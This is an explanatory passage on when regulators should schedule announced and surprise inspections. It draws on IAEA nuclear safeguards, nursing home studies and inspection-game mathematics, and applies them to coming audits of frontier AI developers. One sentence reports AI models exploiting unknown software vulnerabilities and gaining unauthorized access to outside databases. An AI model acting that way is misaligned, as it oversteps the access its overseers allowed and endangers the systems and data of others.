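# Scheduled and Unannounced Inspections: How to Space Them in Audits of High-Risk Technologies

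## What scheduled, unannounced and predictable mean

Inspection means sending outsiders into a plant, laboratory or company to check whether it follows the rules. Governments inspect nuclear facilities, mines, drug factories, restaurants and nursing homes, and private firms inspect their suppliers and franchisees. Lawmakers and AI companies are now working out similar checks for the developers of the most capable AI models. In nearly all these settings, the inspector is absent most of the time, because visits take money and trained staff, they interrupt work at the site, and the inspector's mandate sometimes caps them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It may make no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility with a small quantity of this material, and elsewhere it must keep the number,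 length and timing of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective verification.

A regulator that can make only a few visits each year therefore has to decide when to make them and how much to reveal beforehand. These decisions have different effects, and a regulator can get one right and the other wrong, though it is easy to lump them together as "surprise".

### Kinds of visit

A scheduled inspection is a visit whose date the inspected party knows in advance, whether from a statute, a license or a letter. Scheduling lets the site prepare so that an inspector can watch a full stock count or interview a particular engineer.

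Notice is the time between when the inspected party learns of a visit and when the inspector gets access. An unannounced inspection comes with no notice, or with too little to change what the inspector will find. How much is too little depends on what there is to hide, since two hours is enough time to delete a file but far too little to move a reactor's spent fuel. The IAEA's definition is stricter, and counts an inspection as unannounced only if the state hears nothing about it before the inspectors arrive.

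Short-notice inspections fall between scheduled and unannounced inspections, because they come with some warning but less than usual. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a facility that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. Under a further agreement that many states have signed, the agency can also ask for access to other places on a site where its inspectors are already working, with two hours' notice or, in exceptional circumstances, less.

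A for-cause inspection follows a complaint, an incident or some other specific ground for suspicion. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes such visits to investigate suspected quality problems, follow up complaints and check whether companies have corrected earlier violations. It distinguishes them from surveillance inspections, which monitor the manufacture of products already on the market. The nearest IAEA equivalent is the special inspection, which the agency may make if it considers the information from a state inadequate for its task. The agency must consult the state first, so a for-cause visit need not be a surprise. A company that has reported an accident can also expect a visit. For-cause inspections fall outside the regular schedule because their timing depends on events, though they usually draw on the same pool of inspectors.

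Continuous presence replaces separate visits. The IAEA calls an inspection continuous when its staff keep unbroken knowledge of the material in a facility by witnessing key operations and recording measurements and operating data. Its rules provide for this at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, though an inspector may not have to be on site the whole time. The AI equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the AI developer Anthropic says that its embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. Timing still matters a little, because one evaluator cannot watch everything and staff may learn which records she reads on which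 days.

### Notice and predictability

Predictability is how well a site can tell, from the time since the last visit, when the next one will come. It does not depend on whether the inspector gives notice. If an inspector visits a mine in the second week of every May without calling ahead, the manager can still have everything in order by the end of April.

The IAEA uses separate terms for how an inspection's date is chosen and how much warning the operator gets. A random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date, while a short-notice inspection comes with reduced warning, and neither term implies the other. The agency developed the short-notice random inspection, which combines both, for plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator of such a plant sends operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors then arrive on an unpredictable day. The operator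 therefore commits to its figures before learning whether anyone will compare them with the material in the plant.

Different combinations of notice and timing protect against different things. If inspectors pick a random date but give a week's warning, the site has time to tidy up, but there is no month in which it can safely relax. A site that is inspected unannounced on the same date every year has no time to tidy up on the day, but it can relax for eleven months beforehand.

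Inspection programs meant to surprise often end up close to the anniversary pattern. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) plots the timing of visits in nine American programs: nursing homes, New York City restaurants, mines, public housing, subsidized multifamily housing, and makers of biologics, tobacco goods, drugs, and food and cosmetics. In each program, the time since the last inspection helped considerably in predicting whether the next was close. For nursing homes, federal law requires an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. State health departments reportedly struggle to meet this standard, yet the timing stays fairly regular, with 74 percent of inspections falling between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A home that has gone 14 months without a visit can infer from the legal maximum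 alone that inspectors are due within weeks, though a short-staffed agency may run late.

Predictability varies widely among the nine. The chance of a visit in a given month ranges up to 60 percent for nursing homes but only up to 2 percent for drug manufacturers. A drug maker may know that a visit has become more likely than it was last year, but a visit in any particular month remains unlikely. These curves pool many sites, so a company that knows its own record and how often inspectors visit similar companies may be able to predict its inspections better than the curves suggest.

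### The inspection hazard

The inspection hazard makes predictability measurable. In words, it is the chance that a visit comes in the next short period, given that none has come since the last one. Let the interval be the time between one visit and the next to the same party, with density f and distribution function F, so that F(t) is the probability that the interval has ended by time t. Then

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

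The numerator measures how likely the interval is to end around t. The denominator is the probability that it has lasted until t, and dividing by it limits the calculation to cases in which the party is still waiting. With daily records, the hazard can be calculated by counting. If 400 out of 1,000 past intervals lasted at least until day 350, and 20 of those ended on that day, the hazard on day 350 is 20/400, or 5 percent.

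Three regimes with one visit a year on average show how much the hazard can differ while the inspector's workload stays the same.

Under a fixed date the interval is always 365 days. The hazard is zero on every day before that and certainty on the day itself. (The interval then has no density in the ordinary sense, so the daily version of the definition is the one to use.)

In the second regime, the regulator picks a date from a two-month window around the anniversary of the last visit, with every date equally likely. If t is the number of months since that visit, then between 11 and 13 months f(t) is 1/2, F(t) is (t − 11)/2, and the formula gives h(t) = 1/(13 − t). The hazard is zero for eleven months, jumps to one half per month when the window opens, and rises without limit as the window closes. It rises even though all dates were equally likely at the outset, because each day without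 a visit leaves fewer days on which it can still happen.

In the third regime, the chance of a visit is 1 in 365 every day. In continuous time, f(t) = (1/12)e^(−t/12) and 1 − F(t) = e^(−t/12), so the hazard is always 1/12 per month. Statisticians call such a process memoryless because a party that has waited ten months has the same chance of a visit tomorrow as one that was inspected yesterday.

The table gives the chance of a visit on a given day if there has been none before then. The window here runs from day 335 to day 395.

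| Days since last visit | Fixed date | Random date in a two-month window | Constant daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 340 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.27% |
| 365 | 100% | 3.2% | 0.27% |
| 390 | visit already made | 16.7% | 0.27% |
| 395 | visit already made | 100% | 0.27% |

The middle regime is random only inside the window, though many officials would describe it simply as random. A site under this rule spends about 92 percent of its time at a hazard of zero, hardly less than under the fixed date. The constant chance removes these safe stretches but makes the intervals between inspections irregular. About 37 percent last longer than a year, and 13.5 percent last longer than two. Real programs often fall between the fixed date and the constant chance. Gandhi and colleagues found that in nursing homes the hazard is near zero just after an inspection and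 starts to rise sharply after about 35 weeks.

### What a visit is for

Regulators inspect for two purposes. They want to deter violations, and they want to know how the inspected party is doing.

Inspections deter violations partly through the visit itself, when the inspector finds a fault, orders a correction and perhaps imposes a penalty. But much of the deterrent effect comes on days without a visit, when the party complies because an inspector might come. The effect on those days depends on the hazard of a visit. When that hazard is zero, there is no risk that an inspector will discover a violation that leaves no trace by the next visit.

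An inspection report describes a site as it was at the time of the visit, and it becomes less useful as staff leave, equipment wears and managers change course. Other people may rely on the report besides the regulator. For example, the federal agency that oversees American nursing homes publishes the latest findings on each home for patients and families who are choosing one. Evenly spaced visits limit the age of the newest report, but there is no limit if the chance of a visit is the same every day, and the regulator will occasionally have to rely on a report that is two or three years old.

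Timing that keeps a party alert every day can therefore leave the regulator worse informed, so Gandhi and colleagues treat the right degree of predictability as an empirical question that theory alone cannot settle. A regulator that mostly wants up-to-date information has reason to accept more regular inspections than one that mostly cares about conduct between visits.

### Slack, window-dressing and collision

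Gaming means changing behavior based on when inspections are expected, instead of complying throughout. It takes two forms, each exploiting a different weakness in a timetable.

Slack is the relaxing of compliance when a visit is unlikely. For example, a chemical plant that should test its relief valves every week might stop after its annual inspection and resume in the tenth month. The plant needs no warning to do this, because it can predict the next visit from the date of the last one. In practice, nursing homes lower their effort after an inspection and raise it as the next one approaches.

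Window-dressing means improving appearances just before or during a visit. For example, warehouse staff who learn on Monday that inspectors will come on Friday might spend Thursday clearing a fire exit that has been blocked for months. Shorter notice only partly solves this problem when visits are long. Nursing homes increase their staffing markedly on the day an unannounced inspection starts, and the increase lasts about four days, while the average inspection lasts about five. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as homes calling in extra staff to assist the inspectors, which may be innocent. Even so, the inspectors see a home with more staff than it has in an ordinary week.

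The last term, collision, describes two visits to the same party that overlap, or fall so close together that the second adds little or disrupts the first. For example, an inspector might finish a scheduled review of a laboratory on the 3rd of the month, and a randomly timed visit might follow on the 12th. The second team would read the same logs with only nine days of new entries, and staff would spend the week answering questions again instead of fixing the problems the first team found. Separate inspectorates can also disrupt each other's work. In 1992, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, agreed on an approach, including joint scheduling, that aimed to save inspection effort and equipment.

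Inspections can be close together in time without colliding. The IAEA sometimes inspects two or more facilities in one state at or near the same time to keep an operator from lending nuclear material to a neighboring plant, where the agency would count it again.

### Why the question arises for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had little reason to think about inspection dates until 2026. *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It also explains how California's frontier AI law empowers public bodies to verify what companies claim about such risks. In September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord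 that provides for independent external auditors but leaves open what they must test and who they will be, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The signatories have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois goes further and will require independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules. A yearly requirement settles how often auditors come, but unless someone also varies the dates, a developer will be able to predict the next audit as easily as the mine manager who expects his inspector in May.

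## How long an interval can safely be

The safe interval between audits depends on how quickly a violation can cause harm. A yearly audit leaves time to intervene if a breach takes two years to become a disaster, but it will usually come too late if the breach takes only two weeks.

Detection time runs from the start of a violation to its discovery, and critical time is the longest detection time that still lets someone prevent the harm. For formal agreements, *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines critical time as the longest period within which inspectors must detect illegal activity for the agreement to meet its objectives. The idea comes from the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. A state that takes plutonium from a civilian store still has to work it into bomb components. If inspectors notice the loss before that work is finished, they can raise the alarm while the state can still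 be stopped from building a bomb.

### A deadline or the earliest possible date

In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) treat detection with a critical time as a game that the inspectorate wins if it finds the violation by then and loses otherwise, so finding it a day late is no better than finding it a year late. In the alternative, which they call "playing for time", there is no deadline and each day of delay matters. The violator tries to maximize the expected detection time, and the inspectorate tries to minimize it.

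Setting a deadline for detection suits harm that arrives all at once at the end, such as a finished weapon, while detecting violations as early as possible suits harm that builds up daily, such as a leak into a river. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, reflects both approaches. Its objective is "timely detection" when a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence through "the risk of early detection".

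The two aims can lead to different rankings of the same timetables. Suppose inspectors come twice a year on average and a broken seal stays visibly broken. If the visits are evenly spaced, a violator who breaks a seal just after one of them has 182.5 days until discovery. If the visits are random, with the same chance each day, the wait also averages 182.5 days, so an inspectorate that wants only to shorten the average wait has no reason to prefer either timetable. But if the critical time is 60 days, the evenly spaced visits always come too late for this violator, while random ones sometimes come soon enough. If it is 200 days, evenly spaced visits are the better choice because they always come in time and random ones sometimes don't.

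Avenhaus and Krieger mostly use detection time rather than a deadline, and they call this approach second-best. A full analysis of deterrence would need estimates of what a state gains from an undetected violation and loses from a detected one, which practitioners have not made.

### How the IAEA set its deadlines

The IAEA starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

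The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA glossary of 2022 bases this estimate on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the weapon, so inspectors have slightly more time than it indicates.

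The IAEA held that detection time should roughly match conversion time. It based its timeliness goals, the target detection times listed in the 2001 edition of its glossary, on this principle and used them to decide how often to inspect.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
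| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Every goal is at or above the top of its estimated range, and the goal for metal is about three times the longest estimate. A state that had made all the assumed preparations could therefore finish its metal components weeks before the next monthly visit. The extra time needed for transport and assembly may close part of that gap, but the goals look like a compromise between the physics and the number of inspectors.

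The IAEA's timeliness goals also depended on what the agency knew about the state as a whole. It allowed longer goals where it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, since a state without a hidden conversion plant would have to build one first. The 2022 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary no longer has an entry for the goals in its chapter on safeguards concepts, though its entry on inspection frequency still refers to them for most facilities. The chapter describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, for example the time from diversion to the end of that path. The figures of one month, three months and one year are best read as the classic standard, from which the agency now departs state by state.

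### A yearly count and visits in between

A state could take a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or a few grams at a time. The IAEA calls these abrupt and protracted diversion, and it uses different kinds of visits to guard against each.

Repeated small thefts can show up in the material balance. About once a year, the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors verify the result and compare it with the books, which give the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. A few grams missing on any one day would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, but a year's worth may add up to a detectable gap.

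A yearly inventory check would detect an abrupt diversion of plutonium too late, so the agency adds interim inspections between the scheduled checks. For example, Avenhaus and Krieger describe German stores for spent reactor fuel that have a yearly inventory check and routine visits every three months, matching the three-month goal for irradiated material.

Paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 lets the agency carry out some of its routine inspections without notice, as a supplement to the announced ones and on the principle of random sampling. But whenever practicable, the agency must periodically tell the state about its general program of announced and unannounced inspections, including the general periods in which it foresees them. This makes the unannounced inspections less of a surprise, because their dates are random only within periods the state already knows.

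The IAEA adapts unannounced or short-notice inspections to the type of plant. At fuel fabrication plants, it uses short-notice random inspections, and the operator files its figures before it knows whether inspectors will come. These inspections aim to cover every transfer of nuclear material within the country. They also address borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another for the day of a count, and can replace simultaneous visits to several sites. At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, inspectors have short-notice access to the centrifuge halls, where they look for signs that the operator is diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level. The agency limits how often they enter, partly to protect the operator's technology.

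### Fixed and random visits at the same rate

The protection an unannounced visit adds depends on how long the violation lasts. Suppose a violation lasts c days and leaves no trace afterwards, and an inspector who visits during those days always finds it. Suppose also that the inspectorate can make one visit every T days on average.

With fixed visits, the violator starts just after one of them and has T days until the next. The inspectors always catch the violation if c is greater than T and never catch it if c is less than T.

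With random visits, the chance of a visit is the same every day and equals 1/T. To find the chance that none comes during the violation, divide the c days into n short periods. A visit falls in any one period with a probability of c/(nT), so the chance that all n periods pass without one is (1 − c/(nT))ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−c/T). The inspectors therefore catch the violation with probability

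P = 1 − e^(−c/T).

The start date does not appear in the formula, because the hazard is constant.

Inspectors can also split their budget between fixed and random visits. Suppose they make one fixed visit a year and an average of one random visit a year. If a violator starts just after the fixed visit and finishes within a year, only a random visit can detect the violation, and the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−c/365) for an act lasting c days. An act lasting longer than a year is certain to be detected by the next fixed visit.

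The table compares the three ways to arrange two visits a year. It assumes that the violator knows the fixed dates and picks the best day to start.

| Length of the violation | Two fixed visits | Two random visits on average | One fixed, one random on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| 60 days | 0% | 28% | 15% |
| 180 days | 0% | 63% | 39% |
| 200 days | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| 400 days | 100% | 89% | 100% |

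Fixed dates are better if the inspectorate can afford to keep the gap between visits shorter than the shortest violation it worries about. Seven evenly spaced visits a year are 52 days apart and catch every 60-day violation. Seven random visits a year catch only 68 percent of them, and reaching 90 percent would take 14. Replacing fixed visits with random ones at the same rate reduces detection most, from certainty to about 63 percent, when the violation lasts just longer than the interval between fixed visits. Random visits are better when the inspectorate cannot afford the necessary frequency, because a fixed timetable then offers no protection against a violator who knows it.

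Fixed visits do better if the violator does not know the dates or cannot choose when to act. A 60-day violation that starts on a random date then has a 33 percent chance of overlapping one of two evenly spaced visits, slightly more than the 28 percent for random visits. Random visits sometimes fall close together, and a second visit during the same violation adds nothing. Much of the case for random timing therefore depends on the violator planning around the calendar.

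Such an opponent can also repeat a short violation. With two fixed visits a year, a site could break the rules for 180 days at a time and clean up before each inspection, violating on 360 days a year without any risk of detection. With random visits, splitting a violation into shorter ones does not reduce the risk, which depends on the total number of days exposed. Six 30-day violations carry the same 63 percent chance of at least one detection as a single 180-day violation.

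Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as deterred if the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally. In the simplest case, the party gains G if it violates undetected, loses L if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing for complying. If the chance of detection is P, it will comply when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G. The loss must therefore be more than about 2.6 times the gain at a 28 percent chance of detection, and more than about 5.7 times at 15 percent. With no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough. But 28 percent may be far too low for a state that badly wants a nuclear weapon.

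### Visits that miss the violation

Inspectors do not find everything. Let β be the chance that a visit during the violation misses it. Only a share 1 − β of visits would then lead to a discovery, so useful visits come at an average rate of (1 − β)/T per day instead of 1/T, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − e^(−(1 − β)c/T).

Two random visits a year that each miss a violation half the time detect as much as one perfect random visit a year. The chance of catching a 60-day violation is 15 percent, compared with 28 percent for two perfect visits.

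The German fuel stores show how large β can be. They keep spent fuel in heavy casks. Inspectors cannot look inside a loaded cask, so they rely on seals and cameras. A single cask holds more than enough plutonium for a weapon, so inspectors may need to find just one broken seal among a hundred or so. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for it, enough for 24 to 36 seals. If inspectors check n of N seals at random, they find the broken one with probability n/N. In a store with 100 casks, β would then be between 0.64 and 0.76.

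At these values, a fixed timetable loses most of its advantage for long violations. With a β of 0.7 and two visits a year, a 200-day violation spans one fixed visit and has a 30 percent chance of discovery, compared with 28 percent under random visits. A 60-day violation has no chance of discovery under fixed visits and a 9 percent chance under random ones.

Missed violations also lengthen detection times. Avenhaus and Krieger work this out for a seal that someone breaks just after the yearly inventory check, with three quarterly visits to follow and certain discovery at the next inventory check. Discovery takes at least one quarter. It takes a second quarter with probability β, a third with probability β² and a fourth with probability β³, so the expected detection time in quarters is

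1 + β + β² + β³.

With inspections every three months, the expected time to detection is three months if inspectors never miss, about five and a half months if they miss half the time, and more than seven and a half if they miss 70% of the time. An inspectorate can shorten this time by visiting more often or checking more seals per visit. In the formula for random visits and a single broken seal, only the total number of seals checked per year matters, so two visits with 30 checks each do as well as one with 60. A single long visit requires less travel and paperwork, but radiation limits how long anyone should spend among the casks.

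The formula also treats each miss as independent of the last, which is reasonable if inspectors draw a new sample of seals every time. If the violator has found a hiding place that inspectors never check, the formula overstates the chance of detection, and more visits of the same kind would not help.

### Evidence that outlasts the act

The most important assumption is that a violation is visible only while it lasts. This is true of an overcrowded ward or a switched-off alarm, but many violations leave traces. The IAEA accounts for this when it calculates the chance that inspectors will be looking while there is something to see. For events, this chance depends on how often inspectors check and on the persistence time, which is how long the evidence remains detectable.

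In the formula, c should therefore be the time the evidence stays visible, including any traces. Suppose that a site must keep tamper-proof records for a year. A 60-day violation is then visible for 425 days, and a yearly visit will always find it. Good records are therefore a cheap substitute for frequent visits when the aim is to punish violators. But if the critical time is also 60 days, a yearly visit may find the violation ten months too late to prevent the harm. To estimate its chance of preventing the harm, an inspectorate should set c to the critical time or the visible time, whichever is shorter.

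The formula for random visits also assumes that the violator cannot predict them. Advance notice or a known quota can make them predictable. If the agency promises exactly one random visit a year and makes it in March, the violator knows that no one will inspect the site again until the next inventory check. The calculation above therefore used an average of one random visit a year, which sometimes means two or three and sometimes none.

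In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish remote surveillance, which the operator may be unable to observe, from on-site visits, after which the operator can change its plans. Their earlier study combined this distinction with three others: whether visits can happen at any time or only on set dates, whether there is a deadline, and what errors inspectors make. The combinations give 36 models, and the best dates for interim visits, which the next section covers, depend on which model applies.

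### Replacing fixed visits with unannounced ones

In the 2000s, the IAEA began to replace some fixed interim visits with unannounced or short-notice ones under integrated safeguards, which combine its older and newer inspection powers. It can use integrated safeguards in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The change reduced the number of visits and made them harder to predict.

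Avenhaus and Krieger report that at a fuel fabrication plant in Lingen, in northwestern Germany, inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom attended the yearly inventory check and also came every six to eight weeks. The new approach would cut the IAEA's visits to the inventory check and one or two others a year. The plant handles uranium enriched to at most 5 percent, for which the classic goal was a year, so the yearly check could meet that goal without the interim visits. At a plant that processes powder and gas, inspectors can find a suspicious discrepancy on an interim visit, but only the yearly balance can show that material is missing.

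The change was more drastic for Germany's spent-fuel stores, where the classic goal was three months. In 2010, the IAEA proposed a yearly inventory check plus a random interim inspection with a selection probability of 20 percent and 24 hours' notice. The notice would not help a violator much, because cameras cover the time between the call and the inspectors' arrival. The low selection probability matters more. If it means a 20 percent chance of a visit during the year, with every date equally likely, then someone who breaks a seal just after the inventory check faces only a 5 percent chance (a quarter of 20 percent) of an IAEA visit in the next three months, and the inspectors may still miss the broken seal. Euratom planned a yearly interim visit of its own, which would improve these odds.

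The case for the proposal depends on a longer critical time, because surprise alone cannot make up for the loss of three fixed visits a year. Spent fuel is of little use for a weapon until someone has extracted the plutonium, and a state without a secret extraction plant would need far more than three months. The yearly check may come soon enough if the IAEA is right that there is no such plant. If it is wrong, the critical time falls back to one to three months, and the agency's own visits would probably come too late.

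## Where to place surprise visits between two scheduled ones

After an inspectorate decides how many interim inspections to make, it has to choose their dates. If a fuel store has a yearly inventory check and one interim visit, the inspectors could come at mid-year or on a random day. The better choice depends mainly on whether the operator can tell that a visit has taken place.

Game theorists model the timing of surprise visits as an inspection game. Scheduled inspections occur at times 0 and 1, and the inspector makes k interim inspections between them. The operator chooses when to start a single violation. It tries to maximize the time between the start of the violation and its detection, while the inspector tries to minimize it. In the basic version, every visit finds any violation already under way, and a violation stays visible until someone finds it. A violation that starts just as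 the inspector leaves goes undiscovered until the next visit.

The value of the game is the expected detection time when both sides plan as well as they can. A proof that a number is the value must show that the inspector has a plan that keeps the expected detection time at or below that number whatever the operator does, and that the operator has a plan that keeps it at or above that number whatever the inspector does.

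These games began in arms control. In 1962, the mathematician Melvin Dresher published what Avenhaus and Krieger consider probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature, and he suggested using it to verify a nuclear test ban. Dresher asked only whether inspectors would catch the violation. The version that measures how long a violation goes undetected draws more on engineering. Derman in 1961 and Diamond in 1982 studied when to check a machine that may have failed unnoticed, assuming it fails at the worst possible moment.

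### When the operator cannot see the visit

An agency can carry out some checks without the operator knowing, such as testing the water downstream of a factory or reading records that a company has already handed over. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, call an inspection silent if the operator learns of it only if the inspector raises an alarm.

Suppose the inspector makes one silent visit and draws its date at random from the window between 0 and some latest date b. Let q(t) be the density of that date and Q(t) the probability that the visit has happened by time t. If the operator starts a violation at time s and the visit has already happened, the violation lasts until the scheduled inspection, which is 1 − s away. If the visit comes later, at time t, the violation lasts t − s. The expected detection time is therefore

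D(s) = (1 − s)Q(s) + ∫ₛᵇ (t − s)q(t) dt.

Now suppose the operator waits slightly longer before starting. Each day of delay takes a day off the violation. But the visit may fall within the delay, with probability q(s) per unit of time, and the violation will then last until the end of the year instead of ending almost at once. That is a gain of 1 − s. Differentiating D(s) gives the same balance:

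D′(s) = (1 − s)q(s) − 1.

If D(s) were higher at some dates than at others, the operator would start at the highest point. The inspector does best by making it level across the window, which means setting the derivative to zero:

q(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines b, the end of the window. The integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to b is −ln(1 − b), which equals 1 when b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If an operator starts a violation at b, the surprise visit has already happened, so the violation goes undetected until the scheduled inspection, 1 − b = 1/e later. The expected detection time D(s) is the same for any earlier start and shorter for any later one. The inspector can therefore keep it to at most 1/e of the interval between scheduled inspections, or about 134 days if they are a year apart.

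The operator can also guarantee an average violation length of at least 1/e. It starts the violation at once with probability 1/e and otherwise waits for a random time, chosen so that the probability of having started by time s is P(s) = 1/(e(1 − s)) until s reaches 1 − 1/e. The average starting time is 1 − 2/e, so without an interim visit the violation would last 2/e on average. A visit at time t cuts 1 − t off any violation already under way, so it shortens the average by P(t)(1 − t) = 1/e anywhere in the window, and by less after it. The inspector therefore cannot bring the average below 2/e − 1/e = 1/e, which completes the proof. Avenhaus and Krieger give the same density, window and value, and credit Diamond with solving the game for any number of visits.

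If the interim visit is fixed at mid-year, a violation can go undetected for up to 183 days. Drawing the date uniformly from the whole year does no better. A violation that starts at fraction s of the year then has an expected detection time of (1 − s²)/2 years, which is also half a year for an operator who starts at once. Some of the uniformly drawn visits fall near the end of the year, when they add little because the scheduled inspection is close anyway. The optimal plan makes no interim visit in the last 134 days, since the scheduled inspection limits any violation that starts then to at most 134 days. However, this plan can miss violations that cause harm quickly. If the critical time is 60 days, an operator who starts on day 240 can cause harm by day 300, after the last possible interim visit on day 231 and before the scheduled inspection on day 365.

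To draw the optimal date, the inspector takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits on day 365(1 − e^(−u)). A quarter of the visits fall in the first 81 days, a quarter between days 81 and 144, a quarter between days 144 and 193, and a quarter between days 193 and 231.

An inspectorate that can visit only on certain dates loses part of the benefit of a surprise visit. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solves the game for N equally spaced dates. With three possible dates, at the ends of the first three quarters, the inspector should choose them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the expected detection time is 167 days. It falls to 143 days with 12 possible dates and 135 with 100, and approaches the result for the continuous case, where any date is possible, as N grows. Krieger warns against using the continuous distribution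 for a limited set of dates, and this matters most when there are only a handful. The later book with Avenhaus suggests using the nearest feasible date as a practical solution.

With two silent visits, the value falls to 1/(e(e − 1)) of a year, or 78 days. The first visit takes place between days 0 and 153 and the second between days 153 and 287. One random draw sets both dates, so an early first visit is followed by an early second one, and the two are always 134 to 160 days apart. Drawing the dates independently would sometimes put them close together and leave a long stretch without a visit.

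### When the operator sees every visit

Inspectors who walk through a plant can rarely hide their visit. An operator who sees the visit and knows it is the only one can wait until it is over to start a violation. Against this operator, the plan for silent visits does worse than a fixed visit at mid-year. Its average visit date is day 134, which leaves 231 days until the scheduled inspection, compared with 183 days after the fixed visit.

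If the operator sees each visit and knows k, the value is 1/(k + 1). The inspector spaces the visits so that they divide the year into k + 1 equal intervals, and no violation can then last longer than 1/(k + 1).

The operator starts its violation just after the opening scheduled inspection or just after one of the k interim visits, choosing among these k + 1 moments at random with equal probability. The violation then lasts until the next inspection. The k + 1 intervals between inspections add up to 1 whatever dates the inspector has chosen, so the expected detection time is 1/(k + 1). Avenhaus and Krieger also give this proof, and report that equal spacing remains optimal if the inspector chooses each date only after the previous visit.

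The table gives the expected detection time in days when both sides plan optimally and the scheduled inspections are a year apart.

| Interim visits | Operator cannot see them | Operator sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 365 |
| 1 | 134 | 183 |
| 2 | 78 | 122 |
| 3 | 55 | 91 |

Two silent visits do better than three visible ones. When the number of visits, k, is large, Diamond's value is close to 1/(2k + 2/3), so concealing the visits nearly halves the detection time.

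When the operator sees the visits, surprise does not reduce the expected detection time, which would be the same if the inspector published the dates in advance. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, practitioners sometimes resist this result because they feel that random dates must help by keeping an adversary guessing. Avenhaus and Krieger reply that the inspector may randomize the dates as long as the average dates stay the same, but that this does not shorten the detection time.

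A random plan that averages out at mid-year may still be unsafe, because their model assumes that the operator starts a violation only at the opening inspection or directly after a visit. A real operator can also react when no visit comes. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose between visiting on day 36 and day 329, which averages out at mid-year. An operator who waits until day 37 knows which date was chosen. If the visit has happened, the operator has 328 days until the scheduled inspection, and if not, 292 days until the interim visit. Equal spacing and a uniformly random date are both safe against such an operator.

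The 134-day and 183-day figures also determine when concealment can change an operator's decision. Suppose a violation earns a fixed amount for each day it lasts and brings a fixed penalty when discovered. The operator will comply if the penalty exceeds the daily gain times the expected detection time. One silent visit therefore deters if the penalty is worth more than 134 days of gain, and a visible one if it is worth more than 183. Avenhaus and Krieger show that above the higher figure the inspector can choose a fixed date even if the operator cannot see the visit. In this model, concealment affects whether the operator complies only if the penalty is worth between 134 and 183 days of gain.

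Many checks fall between silent and visible, since a clerk may mention that someone asked for the files. Rothenstein and Zamir's model covers this, although they built it for false alarms. In their game, an inspector who comes before the violation raises a false alarm with probability α. The operator then knows that the visit is over and starts at once. A leak with probability α has the same effect. If visits never miss a violation, the value is

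(α + (1 − α)^((1 + α)/α)) / (1 + α).

A 5 percent chance of a leak raises the expected detection time from 134 to 136 days, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 152. Imperfect secrecy is therefore still worth having, since the formula gives 183 days if the visit always leaks, the same as for a visible visit.

### When visits miss violations

Let β again be the chance that a surprise visit misses a violation already under way. The scheduled inspection at the end of the year still finds every violation.

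Consider one visible visit at time t. If the operator starts at once, the inspector finds the violation at t with probability 1 − β and at the end of the year with probability β, so the expected detection time is (1 − β)t + β. If the operator waits for the visit, it is 1 − t. The inspector should make the two equal, which gives

t = (1 − β)/(2 − β).

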